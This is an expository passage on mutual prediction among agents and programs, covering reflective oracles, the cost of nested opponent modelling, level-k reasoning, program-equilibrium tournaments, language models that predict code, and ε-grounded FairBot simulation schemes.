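3. Give each program a positive prior probability and combine them all into one prediction. A program that consults the oracle can make this combined prediction, so it is on the list too.
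4. Calculate how much each action is worth according to the combined prediction, and ask the oracle which is worth more. A program can do this as well, so the best response is also on the list.

The last step needs the oracle because a program that compared two values by calculating them to more and more decimal places would never finish if they were equal. The oracle gives one answer, at random if necessary. The resulting set includes every computable strategy and the optimal responses of agents who consider every strategy in the set possible, so each agent gives positive probability to the others' strategies.

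A grain of truth is not enough if the players don't know which game they are in. Leike and colleagues describe two Bayesian agents playing matching pennies without knowing it. The matcher repeats heads, heads, tails forever, while the mismatcher always plays heads, so the matcher wins two thirds of the rounds. The mismatcher could win every round by playing the opposite of the matcher's pattern, but its prior assigns high probability to a world in which any departure from heads brings zero reward forever. The matcher has a similar belief about its own pattern. Because neither agent risks deviating, they never learn that their beliefs are wrong.

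Agents that explore more can avoid this trap. In Thompson sampling, an agent picks one hypothesis at random, with probabilities that match its current beliefs, acts for a while as if that hypothesis were true, and then picks again. Leike and colleagues proved that if all the agents do this, then for any chosen margin, the probability that each is playing within that margin of its best response approaches 1.

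Wyeth, Hutter, Leike and Taylor later found that the 2016 paper had not fully solved Kalai and Lehrer's problem. It focused on unknown games and Thompson sampling, whereas Kalai and Lehrer had asked about Bayesian players in a known game. For known games, it asserted that reflective oracles would meet Kalai and Lehrer's conditions, but it neither proved this nor constructed the set of strategies. It also wrongly claimed that every player must know that the others are Bayesian. The later paper constructs the set, proves the result, and extends the method to players with different sets of actions. In repeated matching pennies, Bayesian players who care little about the future end up playing heads about half the time. The theorem guarantees that this happens after a finite number of rounds but gives no upper bound on that number.

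Every version of the result requires all the players to use the same oracle. Wyeth and colleagues call this assumption critical and find it hard to justify for real agents, though they suggest it might be reasonable for members of a common culture or parts of a single mind. In the earlier example, if A consulted an oracle on which both programs cooperate, and B consulted one on which both defect, A would cooperate while B defected.

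### Approximating the oracle

No program can compute a reflective oracle, but Leike and colleagues proved that at least one is limit-computable. A function $f$ is limit-computable if some ordinary program $\phi$, given an input $x$ and a whole number $k$, produces guesses that approach the right value as $k$ grows:

$$\lim_{k \to \infty} \phi(x,k) = f(x).$$

The guesses converge, but nobody can tell how close they are at any stage. In the halting problem, for example, one can guess whether a program ever finishes by starting with "no", running the program, and changing the guess to "yes" if it stops. The guess changes at most once and is eventually right for every program. But if it is still "no" after a billion steps, the program may be about to stop or may run forever. A program that calculates π, by contrast, can stop with a guarantee that its first hundred digits are correct.

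Leike and colleagues' algorithm builds an oracle in stages. At stage $k$ it takes the first $k$ questions on a fixed list and proposes a probability that the oracle will answer 1 to each, rounded to a multiple of $1/2^k$. It then runs the programs in those questions for up to $k$ steps. If their outputs don't contradict the proposal, it moves on to the next stage, which has one more question, one more step and finer probabilities. If no proposal at the next stage fits, it goes back and changes an earlier one. It returns to each stage only finitely many times, so every answer eventually settles, but there is no general way to tell when one has.

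At stage 10, the search allows 1,025 possible probabilities for each of ten questions, or about $10^{30}$ combinations. The algorithm need not try them all, but the proof sets no practical limit on how many it tries. Success at this stage would give provisional answers to the ten questions, based on programs that had run for ten steps each. Leike and colleagues call their solution purely theoretical, though they think the existence of computable approximations suggests practical methods could follow. Their theorem shows that mutually consistent predictions exist and that a program can approach them, but it does not give an agent with a deadline any prediction it can rely on.

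A halting oracle would remove the uncertainty, because a program with access to one could calculate this reflective oracle's answering probabilities to any chosen accuracy in finite time. Leike and colleagues also proved that no single program can solve the halting problem with every reflective oracle it might be given, because the random answers hide too much information. Unlimited computing power of this kind would therefore let an outsider predict agents that use a reflective oracle, but it would not let two agents with halting oracles predict each other in the same way.

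### Agents that predict themselves

The agents described so far predict the world around them and then choose an action. In the framework that Meulemans and colleagues published in November 2025, an agent also predicts its own actions. Each of its hypotheses describes a whole universe, including the agent itself and the other agents. When the agent learns what it tends to do, its expectations of the others can therefore change too.

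This can make cooperation rational in the Prisoner's Dilemma. The agents follow evidential decision theory, under which an agent chooses the action that would be the best news about the outcome. Suppose an agent believes that its counterpart will make the same choice as it does with probability $s$, whether it cooperates or defects. With the payoffs used earlier, it expects $3s$ from cooperating and $s + 4(1-s)$ from defecting. Cooperating has the higher expected payoff when $s$ is above two thirds. A causal decision theorist would reply that the agent's choice does not affect the counterpart's move, and that defecting yields 1 more whichever move the counterpart makes. More computing power would not settle this disagreement, because it is about how to choose.

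Meulemans and colleagues argue that an agent has good reason to expect such similarity. Their agents give more prior probability to universes with shorter descriptions, and a universe with two copies of one agent has a shorter description than a universe with two unrelated agents. Meulemans and colleagues prove that this prior always creates some dependence between the agent's own behaviour and its surroundings, but this does not establish that $s$ exceeds two thirds for any particular counterpart.

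The agents need an oracle to have a grain of truth, and Meulemans and colleagues offer two, the reflective oracle and a new one. The new oracle gives access to a predictor they call a reflective universal inductor. This predictor combines the predictions of all programs that can consult the new oracle, subject to limits on how often they do so.

| | Reflective oracle | Oracle for the universal inductor |
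|---|---|---|
| **Question it answers** | Does this program output 1 with probability above *p*? | Does the combined prediction give this next bit a probability above *p*? |
| **Number of questions** | Unlimited | Limited for each bit of output, with the limit set before the first question |
| **Planning** | Over an infinite future | A finite number of steps ahead |
| **Prior beliefs** | May differ between agents | The same for all agents |
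| **Programs that never finish** | The oracle assigns their missing probability | Their missing probability is left out |

The limits in the second column make these agents sound more realistic than they are. A program may still do any amount of computation between questions, and the definition does not require the oracle's answers to be computable. The limits do make the predictor more like a learned model, since the agent consults one set of predictions instead of asking about arbitrary programs.

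Accurate prediction does not ensure a good outcome here either. Meulemans and colleagues prove that agents with a grain of truth approach a state in which each responds optimally to its own beliefs and observes nothing that contradicts them. But when agents are also uncertain about how their actions affect their rewards, any combination of deterministic policies can satisfy these conditions, given suitable beliefs. Two agents might defect forever because each is convinced that cooperating even once would be catastrophic. Each would correctly predict every move the other makes but never test that belief. Thompson sampling counters such beliefs in agents that do not model themselves, and Meulemans and colleagues leave adapting it to agents that do for future research.

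## What does each further level of nesting cost, and how deep do reasoners go?

Without an oracle, an agent has to stop modelling its counterpart at some depth. A level-0 model predicts an agent by a simple rule, such as "it will repeat its last move", and ignores any predictions the agent makes. A level-1 model treats the agent as responding to a level-0 model of its own counterpart, a level-2 model treats it as responding to a level-1 model, and so on.

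Let $a$ be the number of steps that a level-0 model takes. A higher-level model does $a$ steps of its own work and also has to run the level below. It usually runs that level several times, because one agent rarely knows exactly what the other has seen and has to try each possibility. Let $m$ be the number of cases it runs. Running one program inside another also takes extra steps, so let $s$ be the factor by which simulation slows a program down. The cost $C_k$ of a level-$k$ model is then

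$$C_0 = a, \qquad C_k = a + m s \, C_{k-1}.$$

If we write $r$ for $m s$, this works out as

$$C_k = a\,(1 + r + r^2 + \dots + r^k).$$

The table gives the cost in multiples of $a$ for three illustrative values of $r$.

| Level | $r = 1$ | $r = 2$ | $r = 10$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| **0** | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| **1** | 2 | 3 | 11 |
| **2** | 3 | 7 | 111 |
| **3** | 4 | 15 | 1,111 |
| **4** | 5 | 31 | 11,111 |
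| **5** | 6 | 63 | 111,111 |

Suppose each level has five cases to try and simulation doubles the running time, so that $r = 10$. A level-5 model takes $111{,}111a$ of computation, of which $100{,}000a$ is used to run the simplest models at the bottom. There are 3,125 of these ($5^5$), and each takes 32 times as long to run as it would alone. A limit of $1{,}000{,}000a$ is enough for level 5 but not level 6, and each level after that needs about ten times as much computation as the one before.

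Reducing $r$ helps far more than buying a faster machine. With $r = 2$, the same budget of $1{,}000{,}000a$ reaches level 18. With $r = 1$, each level adds only $a$, but this requires a single case at every level and no slowdown. An agent can also save work by storing results if many of the cases are identical.

Cheap levels still don't let two agents simulate each other fully, since they cannot each be one level above the other.

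### Planners that model other planners

In *A Framework for Sequential Planning in Multi-Agent Settings*, Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi (2005) found the same kind of growth for agents that act repeatedly in an uncertain world. They start from the partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), a standard model of planning by a single agent that cannot see the state of the world directly. The agent keeps a probability for each possible state, updates these probabilities after every observation, and chooses the action with the highest expected total reward.

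Their example is a game with two doors, one hiding a tiger and the other a prize. Opening the prize door earns 10 points, opening the tiger's door loses 100, and listening loses 1. When the agent listens, it hears a growl from the tiger's side 85 per cent of the time. On its last move, the agent should open a door only if it is at least 90 per cent sure where the tiger is. One growl makes it 85 per cent sure, so it needs to hear a second from the same side, which makes it 97 per cent sure.

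With two agents, the game places the tiger behind a random door again whenever either of them opens a door. An agent that has heard two growls from the left therefore needs to know whether its counterpart opened a door between them, because if so, the first growl is no longer evidence of where the tiger is. It may hear a door creak, but creaks are only 90 per cent reliable. To judge what its counterpart did, the agent has to consider what the counterpart may have heard. There are six possible combinations of growl, creak and silence each turn, so there are 36 possible histories after two turns and 216 after three, which is why $m$ is often large.

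In Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi's interactive POMDP, each state that an agent considers possible includes a model of the other agent. A level-0 agent treats the other agent as noise in the environment. A level-1 agent assigns probabilities to level-0 models of the other agent, a level-2 agent assigns them to models up to level 1, and so on. If the agent considers at most $M$ models at each level, solving a level-$l$ problem requires solving on the order of $M^l$ POMDPs. With ten models and five levels, that is about 100,000.

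This matches the recurrence, with $M$ in place of $r$, except that $a$ is now the computation needed to solve an entire POMDP. Even one POMDP is PSPACE-hard to solve for a fixed number of turns. This makes it at least as hard as any problem a computer can solve with memory polynomial in the problem's size, and every known method can take exponential time. For an unlimited number of turns, the problem is undecidable, so no program solves every case. If the nesting is also unlimited, an agent can only approach the right beliefs through successive approximations.

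Later work reduced the computation these models need, but not how fast it grows with each level of nesting. *Monte Carlo Sampling Methods for Approximating Interactive POMDPs* (Doshi and Gmytrasiewicz, 2014) replaces the full range of possibilities with a random sample. But each sampled possibility includes the other agent's belief, which the method must represent with another sample. With 100 samples at each level, for example, one level needs 100, two need 10,000 and three need 1,000,000. The method also considers only the observations an agent is likely to make, which reduces the number of histories without removing the problem. Its error bounds cover only one level of nesting.

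*Interactive POMDP Lite* (2013) describes a similar trade-off between two earlier methods. Sampling reduces the number of beliefs to consider but does not by itself limit the number of possible futures. The other method limits the futures, but the number of beliefs it must handle grows exponentially with how far ahead the other agent plans.

### Level-k reasoning

Some games have only one case to consider at each level, so each step of reasoning takes about as much work as the last. In the guessing game, each player picks a number from 0 to 100, and whoever is closest to two thirds of the average wins. If the others pick at random, their average will be about 50, so the best guess is about 33. If the others all guess 33, the best guess is about 22, and the next two steps lead to about 15 and 10. Only 0 is still the best guess when everyone else picks it too.

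Economists call this level-$k$ reasoning. A level-0 player follows a simple rule or picks at random, and a level-$k$ player best responds to a level-$(k-1)$ player. Rosemarie Nagel introduced the approach in 1995, at about the same time as Dale Stahl and Paul Wilson. She had groups of 15 to 18 people play the guessing game for four rounds. In the first round, guesses averaged about 37 when the target was two thirds of the average and about 27 when it was half. Many guesses were close to what one or two steps of reasoning from 50 would give, and guesses fell in later rounds as players saw the results.

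The average guess was 37, so the winning guess was about 25. A player who reasoned all the way to 0 would have lost to one who took two steps and guessed 22. Because the best guess depends on how many steps the others take, a player who guessed 22 may have been capable of a third step but expected everyone else to take only one.

In the cognitive hierarchy model, which Colin Camerer, Teck-Hua Ho and Juin-Kuan Chong proposed in 2004, a player expects a mixture of all the lower levels instead of just the level below. A level-2 player who thinks half the others are level 0 and half are level 1 expects an average of about 42 and guesses 28 instead of 22. Camerer and his colleagues found that an average of about 1.5 steps fitted the results of many games. Mistakes about the counterpart's depth matter less in this model, but a level-$k$ player has to model every lower level and estimate how common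 each one is.

How much a player loses by stopping early depends on the game. In the guessing game, ten steps bring the guess below 1, so further steps hardly change it. In matching pennies, the best response keeps switching between heads and tails, so a player who stops at level 40 is no closer to a final answer than one who stops at level 4.

Deeper reasoning can still help against opponents who reason less. In 2013, Harmen de Weerd, Rineke Verbrugge and Bart Verheij simulated agents repeatedly playing competitive games such as rock-paper-scissors. The simplest agents predicted an opponent from its past moves. First-order agents could also consider that the opponent was predicting them in this way, second-order agents could consider that the opponent was a first-order agent, and so on. Each agent learned which order of prediction worked best against its current opponent. First- and second-order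 reasoning gave clear advantages, but higher orders added little. If each order took ten times as much computation as the one before, the third would be hard to justify on these results.

### When no finite depth is enough

Ariel Rubinstein's electronic mail game (1989) shows that a long but finite chain of knowledge can lead to a very different outcome from an infinite one. Two players each choose A or B. The right choice for both is A in state *a* and B in state *b*. With illustrative payoffs, each gets 2 if both choose correctly, a player who chooses B while the other chooses A loses 3, and all other payoffs are 0. State *b* occurs a quarter of the time, and only player 1 can see the state.

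In state *b*, player 1's computer automatically emails player 2's computer, which sends a confirmation. Player 1's computer confirms the confirmation, and so on. Each message has a 1 in 1,000 chance of getting lost, and the exchange stops when one does. Each player sees only how many messages their own computer has sent. After two messages have arrived, player 1 knows that player 2 knows the state, and after three, player 2 knows that player 1 knows this.

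If the state were common knowledge, meaning that this chain had no end, the players could always make the right choice and earn 2 each. The following argument shows that they cannot do so when they communicate by email.

1. In state *a*, player 1 chooses A, because B can never pay more.
2. If player 2 receives no email, the state is almost certainly *a*, so player 2 chooses A.
3. Suppose player 1's computer has sent one email and received no reply. Either the email or the reply went missing, and the email is slightly more likely because it went first. So player 2 has probably received nothing and will choose A. Choosing B would lose player 1 about 0.5 on average at best, so player 1 chooses A.
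4. Suppose player 2's computer has sent one confirmation and heard nothing more. The confirmation probably went missing, which puts player 1 in the position described in step 3. So player 2 chooses A as well.

The same reasoning applies after any number of messages. On average, about a thousand are sent before one is lost, but the players still always choose A. They earn 1.5 on average, the same as they would by always choosing A without any email.

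Rubinstein found it hard to believe that real players would choose A after many confirmations. Level-k reasoning suggests one reason they might not. Suppose a level-0 player chooses B as soon as they know that the state is *b*. The steps above then imply that a level-10 player chooses B once their own computer has sent six messages. Two such players would nearly always coordinate and earn almost 2 each. Further levels would make them worse off, because every two levels add one to the number of messages they require.

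The players in this game therefore have limited knowledge and unlimited reasoning, whereas programs that can read each other's code have all the information and lack only the computing power to work through it. Rubinstein's result does not show that such programs must fail to coordinate if they stop reasoning early. It is more of a problem for agents that cannot communicate, if each has to doubt whether the other has modelled it, whether the other knows that it has been modelled, and so on.

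### Deciding when to stop

Level-k models describe how many steps people take but treat the number as a fixed trait. Alaoui and Penta (2016), in *Endogenous Depth of Reasoning*, make it depend on what is at stake. In their model, the $k$-th step of reasoning has a cost $c(k)$, which reflects the player's ability, and a value $v(k)$, which depends on the game's payoffs. The player stops at the smallest $k$ for which

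$$c(k) \le v(k) \quad \text{and} \quad c(k+1) > v(k+1).$$

Suppose that successive steps cost 1, 10, 100 and 1,000, and that each is worth 50. The player takes two steps. The value of each step would have to double to justify a third, and rise twentyfold to justify a fourth. When the cost of a step grows exponentially, even very large increases in the stakes add only a few levels. Under this rule, the player also looks only one step ahead, and so may stop before a high-cost step even if the one after it costs little and is valuable.

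Alaoui and Penta tested the model with a game in which two players each name a whole number from 11 to 20 and receive that many tokens. A player who names exactly one less than the other gets a bonus of at least 20 tokens. If they name the same number, each gets 10 extra. A player who ignores strategy would name 20. The best response to 20 is 19, the best response to 19 is 18, and so on down to 11, which is the best response to itself.

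The best number is exactly one below the opponent's. If the bonus is 20 and the opponent names 18, naming 17 earns 37 tokens, but naming 15 earns only 15. Alaoui and Penta therefore distinguish how far a player can reason from how far they choose to act on it. A player who has taken three steps of reasoning will name 17 against an opponent they expect to take two, but a higher number against someone they think has taken fewer. Against an opponent who seems more sophisticated than they are, they act on all the steps they have taken.

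In their experiment, Alaoui and Penta divided people into two groups, by field of study or by test score, and used these labels to change players' beliefs about their opponents. Some treatments also raised the reward for correct reasoning. In others, a player faced a number that someone in the other group had chosen when playing against a fellow group member, which let Alaoui and Penta examine players' beliefs about their opponents' beliefs. People played as if they had taken more steps of reasoning when the stakes were higher and when they thought their opponents were more sophisticated. Changing the opponent had a stronger effect when the stakes were low.

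These results mean that a person's play in a single game is a poor measure of how deeply they can reason. They don't show that people actually calculate the value of each step before taking it, and Alaoui and Penta say only that people behave as if they did. Someone who made the calculation would have to estimate how useful the next step was before taking it, which could itself require a lot of thought. The model avoids this problem by making the value of a step depend only on the game's payoffs. An artificial agent could similarly set its depth in advance according to how much it stands to gain or lose.

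### Program tournaments with time limits

In tournaments between programs, the organisers can limit how long each program runs. Alex Mennen ran one on LessWrong in 2013 in which each program read its opponent's code before they played one round of the Prisoner's Dilemma. Each program had 10 seconds to return a move. A program that ran out of time was scored as if it had cooperated, while its opponent was scored as if the program had defected, so a program never did better by timing out than by defecting.

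*Prisoner's dilemma tournament results* lists scores for 21 entries. The top three, with 39, 38 and 36 points, ignored their opponents' code and moved at random, and the winner favoured defection. Moving at random makes a program hard to predict and takes almost no computation. But a single tournament was too noisy to show that random play was best. Three entries that always cooperated scored 24, 28 and 26, yet their averages were almost identical when a commenter ran the tournament another 100 times. In those runs, the original winner came third, and the other two random programs came sixth and seventh.

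The new leader, by an entrant called Quinn, was slow to simulate, which raised $a$ in the recurrence for everyone else. It cooperated with programs that always cooperated, and otherwise waited nine seconds before defecting. Quinn explained that any opponent that ran the program twice would exceed the 10-second limit and score 0, whereas an opponent that defected in time would get 1. The delay earned Quinn's program no extra points, but it could reduce a rival's score.

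Four of the longest programs, all by other entrants, guarded against slow opponents by running their simulations in a separate thread with a timer, so that they could stop any simulation that took too long. At least one program without this protection ran out of time against Quinn's. In another LessWrong contest, an entrant who wanted to write a more thorough simulator learned that it would take years to run.

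A later tournament on the prediction-market site Manifold, *Which <=240 character program wins the iterated prisoner's dilemma?*, had tighter limits. Each match lasted between 1 and 100 rounds. Programs could have at most 240 characters of JavaScript, and any program that took more than one second to choose a move was disqualified from the whole tournament. The organiser removed submissions that broke the rules or failed to run properly, leaving 42 of the original 62. He removed one "for daring to simulate" another.

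The winner nevertheless used simulation. It scored 85 points, while the average was 59.5 and every program would have scored 84 if all had cooperated throughout. Before each move, it ran the opponent three times to predict the opponent's current move and its next two moves if the winner defected twice in a row. If the opponent would cooperate now and then defect twice in response, the winner played tit for tat. Otherwise it defected. This let it exploit programs that never retaliated and cooperate with those that did.

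The winning program also limited how deep the simulations could go. When it simulated an opponent, it gave the opponent the code for tit for tat instead of its own code. An opponent that tried to simulate the program it was facing would then run one short line of code and finish quickly. This made the prediction less accurate, since it showed how the opponent would treat tit for tat rather than the winning program. But the winning program played tit for tat against opponents that retaliated, so the difference mattered little where cooperation was possible.

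Four other programs cooperated only with particular entrants, which happened to help the winner slightly, but its author calculated that it would have come first without them. Filan, whose own program came third, recalled that simple checks of an opponent's text were better than nothing for entrants who couldn't fit anything smarter into the limits. The organiser announced that programs in the next tournament would be able to run simulations in a separate thread, which would let entrants deal with opponents that took too long.

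### Language models that read programs

A language model can predict what a program will do by reading it, without running it, but early results on strategic reasoning were poor. *Game Theory Meets Large Language Models* (2025) reports studies from 2023 and 2024 in which models often chose badly in simple coordination games. The models also struggled in ring-network games, where each player's payoff depends on the next player's move, so finding the best move can require several levels of reasoning.

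Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, tested whether models could predict from a program's code what it would do. They asked the models whether each of 239 strategies for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma would cooperate in all of its first ten rounds against an opponent that always cooperated. To stop models from relying on a strategy's name, they also tested versions without comments or class names, and versions in which every name was a random string. OpenAI's o4-mini was right 88.0 per cent of the time without class names and 84.2 per cent of the time with random strings. Models were less accurate on strategies that used randomness.

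More computation improved the predictions. The score of Mistral Small, a model with 24 billion parameters, rose from 40.2 to 79.7 per cent on the original code when it reasoned step by step before answering. But the test involves very little nesting, because the opponent in every question always cooperates and the model never has to predict a program that is predicting another program. The scores also include lucky guesses, since always giving the more common of the two answers would be right at least half the time. More recent models would probably do better, but a higher score on this test would not show how many levels of nesting they can handle.

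In a second experiment, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner had the model Kimi K2 write programs to play against each other. Each run had ten stages, and in each stage both sides submitted a program and the two programs played ten rounds. Before writing a new program, the model could see its opponent's previous one and the results so far. The programs could also read each other's current code while playing. They did this most in the first stage and much less afterwards, although 90.1 per cent of later programs showed some response to the opponent's previous one. The model mostly predicted its opponent between stages, when it could read the old program once and write a simple reply, instead of writing programs that analysed their opponents during play.

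The amount of modelling also depended on the game. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, programs became simpler over time and settled on variants of tit for tat. In a game about collecting coins on a grid, they became more complex. One program simulated the opponent's reply to each of its own possible moves and chose the move with the best resulting score. It assumed that the opponent would grab whatever it could, so its modelling went only one level deep.

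*Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) describes language models in this role as approximate interpreters, which estimate what a program does without executing it exactly. For a long-running program, reading may take far less computation than running it, which would reduce the computation needed at every level of the recurrence. But the errors would accumulate. If each level of a nested prediction were right 88 per cent of the time, and any mistake spoiled the result, a five-level prediction would be right only about 53 per cent of the time.

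## How can programs that run each other be made to stop?

The tournament programs in the last section avoided the regress by setting timers on their simulations or by giving the opponent a short piece of code to run. Either method can make the prediction wrong. Oesterheld proposed grounding, which gives every program a small chance of moving without simulating anyone. Each program can then run its real opponent on the real input. His program for the Prisoner's Dilemma, the ε-grounded FairBot, has two instructions.

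1. With probability ε, cooperate.
2. Otherwise, run the counterpart's program with this program as its input, and play whatever move it returns.

The programmer chooses ε. If ε = 0, the program is program A from the first section, which never finishes when run against a copy of itself.

### Two FairBots halt and cooperate

Suppose both players submit a FairBot with ε = 0.1. Each run has a 10 per cent chance of ending the chain and otherwise starts one more run. The chance that the chain continues past $k$ runs is $0.9^k$, which is 35 per cent for ten runs, 1 per cent for 44 and less than 1 in 37,000 for 100. Since this chance goes to zero as $k$ grows, the programs halt with probability 1.

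The same rule determines the average number of runs in the chain, $R$. The first run always happens, and nine times out of ten a whole new chain follows it, so $R = 1 + 0.9R$. This gives $R = 10$, and in general $R = 1/\varepsilon$. The first of the ten runs is the player's own program, and the other nine are simulations. The other player's program produces a separate chain with its own random numbers, so the whole game takes about 20 runs.

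The chain of simulations has a random length, but it can end only when one program cooperates without simulating. Every program above it copies that move, so both players always cooperate.

The two players don't need the same ε, and only one of them needs to ground its program. *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (Oesterheld, 2022) states the result for any two values between 0 and 2/3, as long as at least one is above 0. So Program A finishes and cooperates if its counterpart is a grounded FairBot. The note also shows that grounded FairBots cooperate with several programs that search for proofs instead of simulating.

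### When deviating does not pay

Suppose one player submits some other program, which cooperates with the FairBot with probability $p$. The FairBot cooperates with probability ε without looking, and otherwise copies a simulated move that is cooperative with probability $p$. In this version of the game, a player gets 3 if the other cooperates, plus 1 if it defects itself. The deviating player's average payoff is therefore

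$$3\,[\varepsilon + (1-\varepsilon)p] + (1-p) = 1 + 3\varepsilon + (2 - 3\varepsilon)\,p.$$

When ε is below 2/3, a deviating player's payoff rises with $p$, so its best option is to cooperate every time and get 3. With ε = 0.1, a program that always defects gets 1.3 and one that cooperates half the time gets 2.15. When ε is above 2/3, the FairBot cooperates without running the other program so often that a program that always defects gets more than 3.

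The choice of ε involves a trade-off between computation and protection, as these values calculated from the formulas show.

| ε | Average runs in a FairBot's chain against another FairBot | Payoff of a constant defector | FairBot's payoff against the defector |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 2.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.1 | 10 | 1.3 | 0.9 |
| 0.01 | 100 | 1.03 | 0.99 |

With ε = 0.5, the chain takes two runs on average, and defection earns less than 3. That is enough to deter defection by a program whose author wants the highest payoff. A smaller ε mainly protects the FairBot against programs that defect anyway.

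It matters that the FairBot copies its counterpart's move instead of being slightly more generous. *Prediction Based Robust Cooperation* notes that a program is not a best response to itself if it cooperates with a probability ε higher than it predicts for its counterpart. If ε is 0.1, a counterpart that cooperates 90 per cent of the time still receives full cooperation from this program and averages 3.1. Against the FairBot with the same ε, it would average 2.83.

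### Tit for tat inside a single game

Oesterheld compares the FairBot to tit for tat. The innermost program in the chain, which cooperates without simulating, is like a tit-for-tat player in the first round. The program that ran it copies its move, as tit for tat would in the second round. Each program further out does the same, up to the real game, which corresponds to the last round.

The payoffs match too. A repeated Prisoner's Dilemma with a 10 per cent chance of ending after each round lasts ten rounds on average. A constant defector facing tit for tat gets 4 in the first round and 1 in each later round, for an average total of 13, or 1.3 per round. Tit for tat gets nothing in the first round and 1 in each later round, or 0.9 per round on average. These are the figures in the table for ε = 0.1.

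Oesterheld turned this likeness into a general method for two-player games. It converts any repeated-game strategy that depends only on the counterpart's last move into a program. With probability ε, the program plays the strategy's opening move. Otherwise it runs the counterpart and responds to the result as the strategy would. He proved that the program inherits properties of the strategy. One of them, he explained to Filan, is how far a counterpart can outscore it.

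Strategies with longer memories don't fit this method. Grim trigger, which defects forever once the counterpart has defected, needs the whole history. The strategy win-stay, lose-shift repeats its own last move if the counterpart cooperated and switches if it didn't. A program following it would have to simulate itself as well as its counterpart, and because it starts two simulations, it might again never finish.

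### Three players

The obvious extension to three players is for each program to cooperate with probability ε and otherwise run both of the others. If ε = 0.1, each run starts 1.8 more on average. Ten levels down, there are about 357 runs on average, and this average keeps growing with each level.

The following branching calculation gives the chance that such a program ever finishes. Let $h$ be that chance. The program finishes if it cooperates immediately, or if it starts two simulations and both finish, so

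$$h = 0.1 + 0.9h^2.$$

This equation has two solutions, $h = 1$ and $h = 1/9$, and the correct one is $1/9$. The chance that the program finishes without simulating is 0.1. The chance that it finishes using at most one level of simulation is $0.1 + 0.9 \times 0.1^2 = 0.109$, and with at most two levels it is about 0.111. As the limit rises, these values approach $1/9$ but never pass it, so the program runs forever eight times out of nine. The game has an outcome only if all three players' programs finish, and the chance of that is 1 in 729.

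Cooper and colleagues prove that if every run starts two more with probability 1 − ε, the chance of finishing is at most $\varepsilon/(1-\varepsilon)$, which is below 1 whenever ε is below one half. A larger ε would let the programs finish, but they would then usually cooperate without first running each other.

Simulating only one of the others, chosen at random, avoids the branching and works in some games. Cooper and colleagues describe a three-player Prisoner's Dilemma in which each cooperator gives every player 1, including itself, and a defector keeps 2. Each program simulates a random other player and copies its move. If one player always defects and ε = 0.1, each of the others ends up defecting about 82 per cent of the time, by copying the defector either directly or through further simulations. The defector gains 1 from its own move but loses about 1.64 from the others' defections,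 so it does worse than if it had cooperated. This works for any ε up to one third.

This approach fails in games where players have to punish the right player. In another example, players 2 and 3 can each cooperate, which gives everyone 3, or defect, which gives the defector 8 and the others nothing. Player 1 can take 3 from one of them and give it to the other. Suppose player 1 simulates player 2 and finds that it defects. Player 2 may have defected first, or it may be punishing player 3 for defecting in a deeper simulation. Player 1 can't tell which from one simulated move, and punishing the wrong player rewards the one who defected first.

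### A shared random sequence

Cooper and colleagues let a program run all the other players' programs by making all the simulations stop at the same point. In their model, random numbers are part of a program's input, so a simulator can choose which numbers the simulated program receives. In the version that works best, all players' programs receive the same endless sequence of random numbers between 0 and 1, and each program does the following.

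1. Find the first number in the sequence that is below ε, and let T be the count of numbers before it.
2. If T is 0, play the opening move of a chosen strategy.
3. Otherwise, run every player's program, including this one, on shortened copies of the sequence. One copy lacks the first number, the next lacks the first two, and so on until T numbers are gone.
4. Arrange the resulting moves as the history of a repeated game with T rounds, and play what the strategy prescribes after that history.

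Suppose ε is 0.1 and the sequence begins 0.62, 0.35, 0.04. Two numbers come before the first one below 0.1, so T = 2. Removing the first number gives T = 1, and removing the first two gives T = 0. The programs run on the sequence with T = 0 play round 1, those run on the sequence with T = 1 play round 2, and the real programs play round 3.

The simulations still branch, but each branch receives a shorter sequence than the branch above it and must stop when it reaches 0.04. No branch can be more than T levels deep, and T is finite with probability 1. A simulated program's input doesn't reveal that the program is in a simulation, since a real game could have started with the same shortened sequence.

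### How many runs it takes

Let $n$ be the number of players and $R(T)$ the total number of runs that one program needs at depth T, counting itself. It runs $n$ programs at each lower depth, so

$$R(0) = 1, \qquad R(T) = 1 + n\,[R(0) + R(1) + \dots + R(T-1)].$$

Subtracting the same equation for $T-1$ gives $R(T) = (n+1)\,R(T-1)$, so $R(T) = (n+1)^T$. When ε is 0.1, the average depth is 9. At that depth, three players need $4^9$, or 262,144, runs for each player's program.

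Nearly all of these runs are repeats. A program given the same sequence and the same counterparts always returns the same move, so three programs and nine shortened sequences give only 27 different simulations, or 28 runs counting the program's own. Storing each result and looking it up the next time, which is called memoisation, reduces the total to $nT + 1$ runs. The original FairBot could not have saved work this way, because each of its simulations used fresh random numbers.

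Memoisation also determines whether the average running time is finite. Cooper and colleagues prove that if at least two of the programs have ε below one half, then without memoisation the average is infinite for every program with ε below 1, even though the programs halt with probability 1. With three players and ε = 0.1, depth T occurs with probability $0.1 \times 0.9^T$ and takes $4^T$ runs, so it adds $0.1 \times 3.6^T$ to the average. Depth 9 adds about 10,000 runs and depth 10 about 37,000, and the total grows without limit.

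With memoisation, this example takes 28 runs on average. More generally, the average running time is finite and polynomial in $1/\varepsilon$, where ε is the smallest value that any of the programs uses. The theorem also requires that choosing a move after $t$ rounds takes time polynomial in $t$. Memoisation removes the exponential growth described in the last section because the many branches contain only a few different computations.

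### What the shared sequence requires

With a shared sequence, simulation achieves essentially everything that Tennenholtz's text-comparing programs can. Cooper and colleagues prove a folk theorem for this case, showing that any achievable outcome that gives every player more than its minimax value can be made an equilibrium by choosing ε small enough. The players can also randomise together, for instance by using a shared number to decide who gets the better deal.

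However, the players have to agree on more than a pair of FairBots would. They need the same source of random numbers, and their interaction matches a repeated game exactly only if they also use the same ε. Oesterheld acknowledged this drawback in his interview with Filan. He added that programs with slightly different values of ε still halt, because they eventually reach a random number below all of them, but the result can't then be analysed as an ordinary repeated game.

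Programs may also have private random numbers, which a simulator cannot reproduce. In Cooper and colleagues' scheme, a simulation that reads a private number returns a special symbol instead of a move, and the other players' strategies can punish this as they would a defection. Oesterheld gave Filan the example of a thief who picks one of 20 things to steal at random, so nobody knows which one to guard. But private randomness can also be harmless or useful, as when a player chooses a password. If the player has to use the shared numbers instead, everyone else can work out the password, and only the threat of punishment stops them from using it.

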